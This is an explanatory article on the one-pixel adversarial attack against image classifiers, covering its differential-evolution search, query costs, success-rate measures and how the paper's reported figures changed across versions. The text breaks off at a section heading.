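# The One-Pixel Attack by Differential Evolution and Its Reception

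## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the one-pixel limit

The one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel in a picture so that an image classifier, a program that names the object in the picture, gives the wrong name. Three researchers at Kyushu University in Japan presented it in October 2017 in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). They reported that changing one pixel could alter the label of 73.8% of the small test photographs they tried, and that the classifier gave the wrong label an average probability of 98.7%. Later versions of the paper lowered both figures.

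### From pixels to class probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel, usually from 0 to 255, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. The classifiers that Su and colleagues attacked are convolutional neural networks, which process these numbers in layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer before it.

A convolutional layer does this with small filters. In the All Convolution Network, one of the attacked networks, each first-layer filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and has 27 weights, one for each colour value in the patch. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and repeats this with the same weights at every position in the picture. This produces a map of where the picture matches the filter's pattern. The layer has 96 filters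 and so produces 96 maps, to which the next layer applies its own filters. Some later layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the maps. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples* that the layers between input and output in such systems represent an object by its edges, fabrics and structures. Training on a large stock of labelled pictures adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

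The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the m logits z_1, …, z_m into m class probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so researchers treat them as a probability distribution (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The classifier's label is the class with the highest value. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax converts these to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the label is "cat". If a change to the picture raises the dog logit to 2.5 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%, and the label becomes "dog".

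Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that encodes the image. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's top label changes, and every attack on the label is an attempt to move an image across it. The network's outputs are called probabilities because of their form, so a network can assign 99% to a wrong label.

### Adversarial examples

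An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In one demonstration the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps between them.

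The words "on purpose" matter in the definition because random noise can do much less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues also added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. A successful adversarial attack therefore shows that a damaging change exists and that a search can find it, but it doesn't measure how often an accidental speck would do the same damage.

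Most work in the field requires the change to be invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the original and altered pictures as seeming identical to the human eye. The one-pixel attack does not quite meet this requirement. Su and colleagues got a picture of a dog classified as each of the nine other classes, but conceded in the caption that a careful viewer can spot the altered pixel. The attack meets only the weaker condition that a person would still call the animal a dog.

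### Few pixels or small changes

Carlini and Wagner list three widely used measures of how much an altered image differs from the original, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, as a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels shows:

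| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 2 steps out of 255 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

Measured by L2 or L∞, the shift at every pixel is much smaller than the other change, but measured by L0 it is as large as a change can be. Early attacks mostly made small changes across the whole image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best known of these. The attack works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts all the pixels at once by the same small amount, each in the direction found.

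An L0 constraint limits how many pixels may change but not how much each one changes, except that the new value must be a legal colour. Others had attacked under such a limit before Su and colleagues, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had even tried single pixels in 2016, but these attacks usually needed to change more pixels. Su and colleagues reproduce one example for comparison that alters about 4% of the pixels, which a viewer can easily notice. Researchers have not settled which measure comes closest to human sight. Carlini and Wagner declined to pick one because, they argued, none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

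### The one-pixel problem

Let x be the original image, e the change added to it, and f_adv the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong class "adv" of the attacker's choice. The attacker's problem, in the form that Su and colleagues gave it, is then:

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d

Here ‖e‖₀ is the L0 distance, the number of pixels where e is nonzero, and the one-pixel attack is the case d = 1. The published paper prints "<" where it must mean "≤", since no pixel could change under the strict sign with d = 1. The authors also ran the attack with three and five pixels.

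"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" describes the problem geometrically, treating each pixel as one number, so changing a pixel moves the image along one axis of the space of images. For an image of only three pixels, the attacker would search three perpendicular lines that cross at the original. This description is exact for grey images, but a pixel in a colour image has three values, and the attack may change all of them at once. The attacker therefore searches a three-dimensional box of colours at each position in a colour image, rather than a line. Carlini and Wagner also count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed.

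Five numbers describe a one-pixel change, two for the position and three for the new colour. With 256 levels for each colour channel, there are about 16.8 million possible colours, so an image of 1,024 pixels allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes. That is far too many to try for each image, so Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones from the differences between existing ones.

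Most attacks followed the gradient, which gives the slope of the network's output with respect to every input value. The slope is a good guide when every pixel shifts slightly, but it may be a poor guide to the output after a pixel changes from dark green to bright yellow. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a limited number of pixels, measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of such changes on the margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Partway through attacks on several pixels, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench collection, and slightly negative on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier.

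The gradient's sign, which indicates whether to raise or lower each colour value, still matched the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine RobustBench classifiers, compared with 12.5% by chance. A search that ignores the gradient therefore loses some information, though less than it would for small changes across the whole image.

### The attacker's aim and access

A targeted attack succeeds only if the label changes to one chosen class, while a non-targeted attack succeeds if it changes to any class other than the correct one. Yuan and colleagues describe two usual ways to run a non-targeted attack. One is to run several targeted attacks and keep the best result. The other is to lower the probability of the correct class and accept whichever label then ranks highest. Su and colleagues used a version of the first method on small photographs and the second on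 large ones.

Targeted and non-targeted success rates can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and, for every image, changing one pixel can produce exactly two of the nine wrong labels. The targeted success rate over all pairs of image and target is 2 in 9, or 22%, while the non-targeted rate is 100%.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies. NIST divides black-box attacks by what the replies contain. Decision-based attacks get only the final label, while score-based attacks also get probabilities or other confidence scores. The one-pixel attack needs these scores, so Su and colleagues call it "semi-black-box". If a changed pixel raises "dog" from 24% to 30% while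 "cat" stays on top, an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the search is making progress, but one who sees only labels cannot. The effort a black-box attack takes is measured in queries, each of which is one run of the classifier on one modified image.

### Success rate and confidence

The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack changed. This definition does not specify whether to count images that the classifier already mislabels. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a network is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong label need not change anything in the other 20% of cases.

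Suppose a network labels 85 of 100 photographs correctly. An attacker finds a pixel that changes the label for 34 of those 85, and for 12 of the 15 that the network had wrong from the start. At least three success rates fit these facts:

| What counts | Successes | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled images whose label changes | 34 | 85 | 40% |
| All images whose label changes, whatever it was before | 46 | 100 | 46% |
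| All images that can end with a wrong label, including the 15 that needed no attack | 49 | 100 | 49% |

The gap between the two rates widens as the classifier gets less accurate. If the network had labelled only 60 photographs correctly and the attack had changed 24 of them, the top row's rule would still give a rate of 40%, but the bottom row's would give 64%, because it also counts the 40 photographs that the network had mislabelled before the attack.

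Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label after a successful attack, and papers usually report its average. This average leaves out failed attacks, so a method with a 1% success rate can still have an average confidence of 99%. An attack can also succeed with low confidence, because the wrong label only needs a higher probability than each of the others. If the other labels share the remaining probability evenly, anything above 10% is enough with ten classes, and anything above 0.1% is enough with a thousand.

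### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most tests of the attack use one of three public collections of labelled images. One of these, MNIST, contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Because each pixel has a single brightness value, an MNIST image allows only about 200,000 one-pixel changes, few enough for a computer to try them all.

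The 2017 claim is based on CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The original test set contains 10,000 of these, 1,000 from each class. For their main experiments, Su and colleagues instead drew on a set of 300,000 test images from a Kaggle contest.

ImageNet is much larger and closer to everyday photography. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used in the yearly recognition contest, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Some of the classes are similar to each other, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph has one correct label. The photographs come in many sizes, and Su and colleagues resized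 theirs to 227 by 227 pixels.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Values per image | One pixel as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 by 28, grey | 10 | 784 | 1 in 784 (0.13%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32, colour | 10 | 3,072 | 1 in 1,024 (0.098%) |
| ImageNet, resized | 227 by 227, colour | 1,000 | 154,587 | 1 in 51,529 (0.0019%) |

A single pixel takes up about fifty times as much of a CIFAR-10 photograph as of a resized ImageNet one. If a CIFAR-10 image were printed ten centimetres wide, each pixel would be a square about three millimetres across.

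## How differential evolution searches for a pixel

Differential evolution (DE) comes from engineering and is twenty years older than the one-pixel attack. Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, sought the best values for several parameters at once in problems where one can only try values and measure the result. Storn had used the method to design digital filters with 18 and 60 parameters. A one-pixel change has only five parameters, and measuring its result takes one query to the classifier.

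Older methods of this kind changed each candidate by random amounts from a distribution that the user fixed in advance. Storn and Price's algorithm takes the amounts from the population itself. It picks two candidates at random, subtracts one from the other, and adds part of the difference to a third. The differences are large while the candidates are far apart, so the search ranges widely. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search makes smaller adjustments, without the user having to decide when to switch.

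### The first 400 candidates

In the one-pixel attack, the candidate solution (12, 20, 200, 40, 90) sets the pixel at column 12, row 20 to red 200, green 40 and blue 90. Su and colleagues start each run with 400 random candidates. Every position in the image is equally likely, and in the third version of the paper (February 2018) the colour values come from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.

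That curve is very wide for values that must lie between 0 and 255. Almost a third of its draws fall outside the range, so about two thirds of the starting colours have at least one illegal value. The third version does not state how the program handled these values. If it moved each one to the nearest legal value, as is common, many of the starting pixels had at least one colour channel fully on or fully off.

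The 400 random starting positions cover about a third of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and most of those pixels are tried in only one colour. In a 227 by 227 ImageNet photograph, they cover fewer than one pixel in a hundred. Storn and Price advise a population of five to ten times the number of parameters, which would be 25 to 50 here. Su and colleagues used at least eight times as many but still call their starting set relatively small.

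### Making a child

In each generation, the algorithm makes 400 new candidates, called children. For each child it picks three different candidates at random, r1, r2 and r3, and combines them number by number:

child = r1 + F(r2 − r3)

The scale factor F sets how much of the difference to add. Su and colleagues set it to 0.5, the value that Storn and Price suggest trying first. One update then looks like this:

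| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| r2 | 18 | 8 | 255 | 10 | 60 |
| r3 | 10 | 14 | 155 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.5(r2 − r3) | 4 | −3 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| Child | 16 | 17 | 250 | 10 | 110 |

The child changes a pixel four columns and three rows away from r1's pixel and gives it a stronger red. In the first generation, a typical step is about five pixels along each axis. The rule treats positions and colours as quantities that vary smoothly, so it can do better than guessing only if nearby pixels and similar colours tend to have similar effects on the classifier.

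Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign inside the bracket, in both the first and the third version. With a plus sign, the child's red value in the example would be 405. This does not prove a misprint, because the standard rule can also leave the legal range, as when 200 + 0.5(255 − 55) gives 300. The plus sign's effect on the whole search is better evidence. On average, the children's numbers would be twice as large as those of the existing candidates. Columns average 16.5 in the first population, so the children's columns would average 33, but the image has only 32. Fewer than a quarter of the children would land inside the picture. The search could also never settle, because three identical candidates would produce a child with every number doubled, whereas the standard rule would produce a copy.

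Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the plus sign again in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, a companion paper about changing five pixels. But they explain in words that a child is one candidate "plus the difference (scaled by the factor F)" between two others, which also fits the standard rule. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint that they carried over from one paper to the next.

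### Parent against child

The 400 candidates form a numbered list. Each child is compared only with its parent, the candidate at the same place in the list. Measuring the child's fitness takes one query, and the better of the two keeps the place. If the attacker wants the label "dog" and the parent's pixel raises the probability of "dog" to 24%, a child that raises it to 31% replaces the parent, while one that reaches only 20% is discarded.

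Despite the name, the parent contributes nothing to its child in the one-pixel attack. Storn and Price's full method includes a step called crossover, in which the child takes some of its numbers from the parent. If the parent in this example were (25, 5, 30, 90, 200), crossover might replace the position of the child in the table with the parent's and keep the child's colour, which makes (25, 5, 250, 10, 110). Su and colleagues left this step out, which Storn and Price's method allows. Its crossover constant sets the chance that each number comes from the new combination rather than the parent, so a constant of 1 means no crossover. Storn and Price recommend trying 0.9 or 1 to see whether a quick solution is possible.

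Differential evolution (DE) compares each child only with its parent, which keeps the population varied. Many other evolutionary algorithms compare candidates across the whole population, and the descendants of a few strong early candidates can soon fill it. In DE, a mediocre candidate survives unless its child is better, so the population can keep several promising pixels at once.

A candidate in the list is replaced only by a better one, so fitness cannot get worse from one generation to the next. In the latest version of the paper, Su and colleagues plotted the probability of the true class over 100 generations for images they had attacked successfully, and took the steady fall of the average as a sign that evolution worked as expected. The replacement rule weakens this evidence, because it prevents the curve from rising even if the method of making children is poor. The individual curves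 are more informative. Some fall smoothly, while others drop sharply between two generations, as they would if a single child had a much better pixel or colour.

### Fitness and stopping

Fitness is the probability of the target class in the targeted runs on CIFAR-10, where higher is better, and the probability of the true class in the non-targeted runs on ImageNet, where lower is better. Su and colleagues derived most of their non-targeted results on CIFAR-10 from the targeted runs. They attacked each photograph nine times, once for each wrong class, and counted a non-targeted success if any of the nine attacks succeeded.

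In the third version, a run lasts at most 100 generations. A targeted run ends earlier if the target class's probability exceeds 50%. At that point no other class can be more probable, so the attack has succeeded. A run that reaches the generation limit can still succeed with the target class below 50%, as long as no other class is more probable.

The ImageNet runs end early when the probability of the true class falls below 5%. This doesn't guarantee success, because 4% can still be the highest of a thousand probabilities, so Su and colleagues compared the true class with the most probable wrong class at the end of each run. The fitness function measures only the probability of the true class, so the search doesn't select for raising the probability of any particular wrong class. Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence of their successful ImageNet attacks to this fitness function.

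The latest version of the paper tests both targeted and non-targeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set. To save time, it limits each targeted run to 300 candidates and 50 generations, or 15,000 queries, so trying all nine targets takes 135,000. A single non-targeted run, which lowers the probability of the true class, needs at most about 40,000. The two approaches had success rates within about three percentage points of each other on all three networks, although they were tested on different samples of images. An attacker who will accept any wrong label therefore seems to gain little from the nine targeted runs.

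### The cost in queries

Each child requires one query, and the algorithm can store the parents' scores instead of querying them again. A full run of 100 generations therefore takes 40,000 queries, plus 400 for the first population. A CIFAR-10 photograph has roughly 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, so a full run makes about one query for every 430,000 of them. Running the attack once for each of nine target classes raises the upper limit to about 360,000 queries per photograph.

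Successful runs usually stopped well before the limit. Su and colleagues give the average number of queries it took to produce an adversarial image for four convolutional networks, three of them trained on CIFAR-10 and one, AlexNet, on ImageNet:

| Network | Average queries | Generations of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 31 |
| All Convolution Network | 16,000 | 40 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 |
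| AlexNet | 25,600 | 64 |

The description suggests that these averages leave out failed runs, which would make the method look more efficient than it is. A failed run uses its full query budget. On the All Convolution Network, about one targeted run in five succeeded, so the average over all targeted runs would be about 35,000 queries, more than twice the figure in the table.

Two details in the latest version also suggest that the query counts are not exact. That version replaces the ImageNet experiment with one on a different sample of photographs, yet the AlexNet average is still 25,600. It also reports 80,000 evaluations per image for DE in a comparison with random search, twice what 400 candidates and 100 generations allow.

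A researcher with a copy of the network can run tens of thousands of queries with a modest amount of computing, but an attacker who must send every image to someone else's system would find it much harder. Zhou (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, calls the existing approaches unusable because of the computation and time they need, and looks for ways to reduce the number of queries.

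### How the stopping rule changed the confidence

Between the first version of the paper and the third, the authors kept the population of 400 and the scale factor of 0.5 but changed most of the other settings:

| Setting or result | First version (October 2017) | Third version (February 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Most generations allowed | 75 | 100 |
| Most queries after the first population | 30,000 | 40,000 |
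| Target probability that stops a run | above 99% | above 50% |
| Spread of the starting colours around 128 | 75 | 127 |
| Average confidence, All Convolution Network | 98.4% | 79.4% |

The change in the stopping rule probably explains most of the fall in confidence. In the first version, a run that had already changed the label kept improving its pixel until the target class passed 99% or the generations ran out. The 98.4% average therefore means that most successful runs could get close to the threshold, but it doesn't measure how confident the network was when its label first changed. In the third version, the search stopped at the first candidate above 50%, so the average fell even though the network had not become harder to fool.

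Even so, the average confidence of 79.4% is well above the 50% threshold, so the winning child must often have jumped far past it. This fits the sharp drops in some of the fitness curves. The jump was smaller on VGG16, where the average confidence was 65.3%. In the third version, the dog photograph that one pixel could move to all nine other classes got each wrong label with about 100% confidence, so a low threshold does not rule out very confident mistakes.

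The new limits could not by themselves have reduced the success rate, because a targeted run that passes 50% has already succeeded and 25 extra generations can only help. The non-targeted rate on this type of network still fell from 73.8% to 68.7%, so something else must have caused the drop, such as the new sample of images, the retrained network or the wider spread of starting colours. Hyperparticle's GitHub reimplementation, *One Pixel Attack*, kept some of the old settings and ran DE with 400 candidates and 75 generations.

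### The reasons for choosing DE

Su and colleagues say they chose differential evolution because it needs no gradients, is less likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and is simple.

DE needs no gradients, so it can attack even a network that has no usable gradient. It also spares the attacker from training a substitute network to imitate the target. The experiments do not test all of this, because all four networks are ordinary convolutional networks whose gradients anyone with the weights can compute. They show that an attacker can do without the gradient, but not how much the gradient would have helped.

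The argument about local optima is weaker. A local optimum is a candidate that no small adjustment improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere. A search that follows the slope stops there, but a scattered population may have other members in better places. The paper's first version described DE as "known for finding global optima" but conceded that it does not guarantee finding them. The third version claimed only that DE is relatively less subject to local minima.

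Storn and Price's tests support this milder claim. On their first set of test functions, several of which have many local minima, DE was the only one of three methods that found the global minimum every time. The other two were forms of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local minimum. But the test functions were mathematical formulas, not classifiers, and Storn and Price had no proof that DE converges. Su and colleagues compared DE on the one-pixel problem with random search, which succeeded less often, but not with a gradient-based or greedy search.

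The attack probably doesn't need a global optimum either. Any pixel that changes the label will do, and the third version's runs stop at the first candidate above 50%. The quality of the search matters more when a run fails, because a suitable pixel may still exist even if DE did not find one in some 40,000 tries. The authors expect that more generations or a larger population would raise their success rates. Their figures are therefore lower limits on how many of the tested images a single pixel could change.

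DE is simple in that the rule for making children fits on one line and the attacker has only a few settings to choose. The first version of the paper also says that DE, unlike earlier attacks, solves no explicit target function. This is hard to accept as written, since the probability of the target class is such a function, though DE assumes nothing about its shape.

### Five pixels and a penalty for visible change

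The one-pixel attack's fitness function does nothing to keep the new colour close to the old one. In the third version of the paper, the average change ranged from 100 to 115 steps per colour channel, depending on the network, on a scale of 255. The latest version gives a range of 123 to 158. A pixel that differs so much from its neighbours can be easy to see.

In the companion paper, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels and made the search pay for it. A candidate now has 25 numbers, five for each pixel. The attack is non-targeted, and its fitness, which the search tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

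fitness = 0.25 × P + 0.75 × C

P is the probability of the true class. C is the average colour change per changed pixel, summed over red, green and blue and divided by 256. The weights penalise visible changes heavily. Lowering P from 90% to 10% improves the fitness by 0.2, but a colour change of about 23 steps in each channel cancels the gain. The paper reports that putting more weight on P drastically increased the size of the changes.

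They also used this attack to test settings that the one-pixel paper had taken for granted. On the All Convolution Network, raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate from 70.6% to 72.0% and the average colour change from 20.3 to 25.7 steps. Letting children inherit their parent's positions or colours made almost no difference. They concluded from this that a successful change depends on a specific colour at a specific place, so copying only one of the two does not help.

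That is plausible, but the success rates are poor evidence for it. Each rests on 500 photographs, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the whole range across the crossover settings was only 70.9% to 72.3%. The effect of F on the colour change is larger, and it appeared on all four networks. In the following results crossover is nearly off, and the colour change is the average number of steps per channel:

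| Network | F | Success rate | Confidence | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolution Network | 0.1 | 71.9% | 90.3% | 20.4 |
| All Convolution Network | 0.5 | 72.3% | 88.7% | 24.6 |
| Network in Network | 0.1 | 77.6% | 99.9% | 14.8 |
| Network in Network | 0.5 | 78.2% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 56.5% | 67.4% | 23.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 61.3% | 73.1% | 24.6 |
| AlexNet | 0.1 | 31.9% | 14.9% | 2.4 |
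| AlexNet | 0.5 | 26.7% | 14.8% | 6.2 |

The abstract of the 2018 preprint makes the attack look slightly better than any single row of results does, because it combines the higher CIFAR-10 success rates from F = 0.5 with the smaller colour changes from F = 0.1. The difference matters most for VGG16, where the attack succeeded on 61.3% of images at F = 0.5 but on 56.5% at F = 0.1.

The penalty makes the attack less successful. Changing five pixels altered the label of 86.3% of images on Network in Network without the penalty, and about eight percentage points fewer with it. The method also does little to reduce the total amount of change. On the All Convolution Network, five pixels that each shift by 20 steps per channel add up to 100 steps, the same as the one-pixel attack's average in the third version. But spreading the change over five pixels makes the L2 distance less than half as large.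 The authors present sample pictures in which few or none of the altered pixels stand out, but they did not test this with viewers.

The new attack also used more queries, with every variant averaging the full 40,000. This is unsurprising because a run could end early only if the fitness fell below 0.007, and a colour change of 20 steps per channel keeps the fitness far above that even when the probability of the true class is zero.

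The attack on AlexNet used 250 ImageNet photographs and the same number of queries. With F = 0.1, it changed the label of 31.9% of them by altering five of each image's 51,529 pixels by an average of only 2.4 steps per channel. Such a small change could hardly move an image far, so many of these photographs were probably already very close to a decision boundary. The new label's average probability of only 15% also suggests this.

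## The CIFAR-10 experiments and their changing success rate

Between October 2017 and October 2019, the success rate in the abstract of the one-pixel paper fell from 73.8% to 67.97%. During that time the paper also gained a second experiment, on the original CIFAR-10 test set, in which changing one pixel altered the label of only 23% to 35% of the photographs. The abstract doesn't report this much lower rate. The success rate depends on which photographs are tested, and the well-known figure comes from an unusual set.

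### Three networks and nine attacks per photograph

Su and colleagues trained three common types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The All Convolution Network (AllConv) has nine convolutional layers. Network in Network (NiN) also has nine, but some of its filters cover a single position and combine the values from different maps there. VGG16 is the deepest, with thirteen convolutional layers followed by layers in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer.

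For each network the authors drew 500 photographs at random from the Kaggle test set and worked out the non-targeted rate from nine targeted attacks on each. The final version of the paper has these results for one pixel:

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Targeted success rate | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Non-targeted success rate | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
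| Average confidence | 79.40% | 75.02% | 67.67% |
| Wrong classes reached per photograph | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The last row is nine times the targeted success rate. In February 2018 Su and colleagues reported 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 classes, which did not match the targeted rates in the same paper. They later corrected the mismatch.

If each targeted attack on AllConv had an independent 19.82% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.1982)⁹, or 86%, of the photographs. The observed non-targeted rate was 69%, so the successes must have been concentrated on some photographs. When at least one attack on a photograph succeeded, an average of 2.6 of the nine did on AllConv, 2.9 on NiN and 2.3 on VGG16. All nine attacks failed on 28% to 36% of the photographs, depending on the network.

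The size of the experiment is unclear. The paper describes five batches of attacks, three with one pixel and one each with three and five pixels. Each batch consisted of nine attacks on each of 500 photographs, or 4,500 runs, for a total of 22,500. But the paper reports 36,000 adversarial images, which would take eight batches even if every run succeeded, and most of the one-pixel runs failed.

The non-targeted rates raise a similar doubt. Any percentage of 500 photographs must be a multiple of 0.2%, but 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53% are not. These rates may leave out some photographs or be averaged in some other way. The 73.8% reported in October 2017 does fit, since it equals 369 out of 500 photographs.

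### Cats, dogs and ships

Some wrong labels were much easier to produce than others. On the Kaggle photographs, Su and colleagues could often get a cat classified as a dog but hardly ever as an automobile. If changing one pixel often moved images from class A to class B, it also tended to move images from B to A.

One would expect this pattern if the attack works mostly between classes that the classifier already separates poorly. The Kaggle experiment could exaggerate the effect, because it included photographs that the networks had already labelled wrongly. But dog and cat stood out again in the experiment on the original test set, which used only correctly labelled photographs, so the networks' initial mistakes cannot fully explain the pattern.

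A few classes broke the symmetry between original and target classes. On NiN, ships often changed into something else, but other things seldom changed into ships. On AllConv, deer were the exception. On the original test set, one pixel frequently turned ships into airplanes, but not the reverse. "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" suggests that the images of such a class may lie close to a decision boundary, or that the class's region of image space may be long and thin.

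Su, Vargas and Sakurai doubt that an attacker could exploit a class whose images are easy to turn into other classes, because the exceptions differed from one network to another. Their earlier results support them. In October 2017 the exception on AllConv was the cat. One pixel could easily turn cat photographs into other classes but rarely turned other photographs into cats. By February 2018 the exception on the same type of network was the deer.

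Some of these exceptions could also be due to small samples. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of original and target class. If the 500 Kaggle photographs were evenly spread across the classes, each pair had about 50 attacks, and a success rate of 20% would mean ten successes. Chance alone could easily make that six or fourteen. The targeted runs on the original test set produced even fewer successes per pair, with 92 on AllConv across all 90 pairs. The cat and dog pattern, which appeared in both experiments, is much better supported than any one-way exception.

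### Three and five pixels

In October 2017 the authors attacked AllConv with one, three and five pixels under the same settings. The November 2017 version also took its three- and five-pixel results from AllConv. From February 2018 on, the table's caption assigns the three-pixel result to AllConv and the five-pixel result to NiN:

| | October 2017 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, non-targeted | 73.8% (AllConv) | 68.71% (AllConv), 71.66% (NiN) |
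| Three pixels, non-targeted | 82.0% (AllConv) | 86.53% (AllConv) |
| Five pixels, non-targeted | 87.3% (AllConv) | 86.34% (NiN) |
| One pixel, targeted | 23.46% (AllConv) | 19.82% (AllConv), 23.15% (NiN) |
| Three pixels, targeted | 35.52% (AllConv) | 40.57% (AllConv) |
| Five pixels, targeted | 42.78% (AllConv) | 44.00% (NiN) |

The final three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, so they do not show whether the two extra pixels help. A reader who overlooks the network names could conclude that they do not, and the main text of the final paper adds to the confusion by still describing both experiments as attacks on AllConv. The October 2017 results do allow the comparison, and in them the non-targeted success rate rises by five percentage points from three pixels to five.

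Extra pixels helped targeted attacks more than non-targeted ones. On AllConv, changing three pixels instead of one doubled the targeted success rate in the paper's final version but raised the non-targeted rate by only about a quarter. Changing one pixel was already enough to give many photographs a wrong label, so changing more mostly increased the number of wrong labels they could be given. With five pixels, Su and colleagues could move a considerable number of photographs to eight different wrong classes.

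### From 73.8% to 67.97%

The headline figure changed meaning after the first version. The 73.8% of October 2017 was the result on AllConv alone. Every later headline is a plain average of the rates on three networks:

| Version | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 | Headline rate | Headline confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | 73.8% | – | – | 73.8% | 98.7% |
| 16 November 2017 | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% | 70.97% | 97.47% |
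| 16 February 2018 | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 68.36% | 73.22% |
| October 2019 (journal) | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | 67.97% | 74.03% |

The journal version's figure of 67.97% is the average of the success rates on three networks (68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53%), each measured on 500 photographs drawn for that network. The abstract presents this average as the share of natural images in the Kaggle test set for which changing one pixel can change the predicted class, but it is not a share of any one set of images.

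The success rate first dropped from 73.8% to 70.97% entirely because of adding two networks, mainly VGG16, while AllConv's rate stayed the same. In February 2018 AllConv's rate fell by five points and VGG16's by two and a half, which lowered the average to 68.36%. It then fell to 67.97% because NiN's rate dropped by 1.19 points.

None of this is strong evidence that the networks became harder to fool. A success rate p measured on n photographs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) from the choice of photographs, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. With 500 photographs and a rate near 70%, that is about four percentage points either way. For the difference between two such samples it is nearly six points, which is more than AllConv's rate fell between November and February. The experiment was also too small to justify reporting the headline rate to two decimal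 places.

The 98.7% confidence in the first version matches the average for the one-, three- and five-pixel attacks (98.37%, 98.76% and 99.02%). The headline figures in the February 2018 and journal versions cover only the one-pixel attack.

The lower stopping threshold would account for most of the fall in confidence after 2017, but the later versions of the paper give different values for it. Su and colleagues put the threshold at 50% in the February 2018 version and 90% in the final one, yet both versions report identical success rates, confidence and average numbers of queries for AllConv. The same runs cannot have stopped at both thresholds, so one description must be wrong.

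If 90% is correct, it was not far below the first version's 99%, so most of the drop in confidence must have had another cause. One possible cause is a retrained network with less extreme outputs. The authors noted in October 2017 that their classifier sometimes gave one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A network like that would produce very high confidence after almost any successful attack.

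### The Kaggle test set

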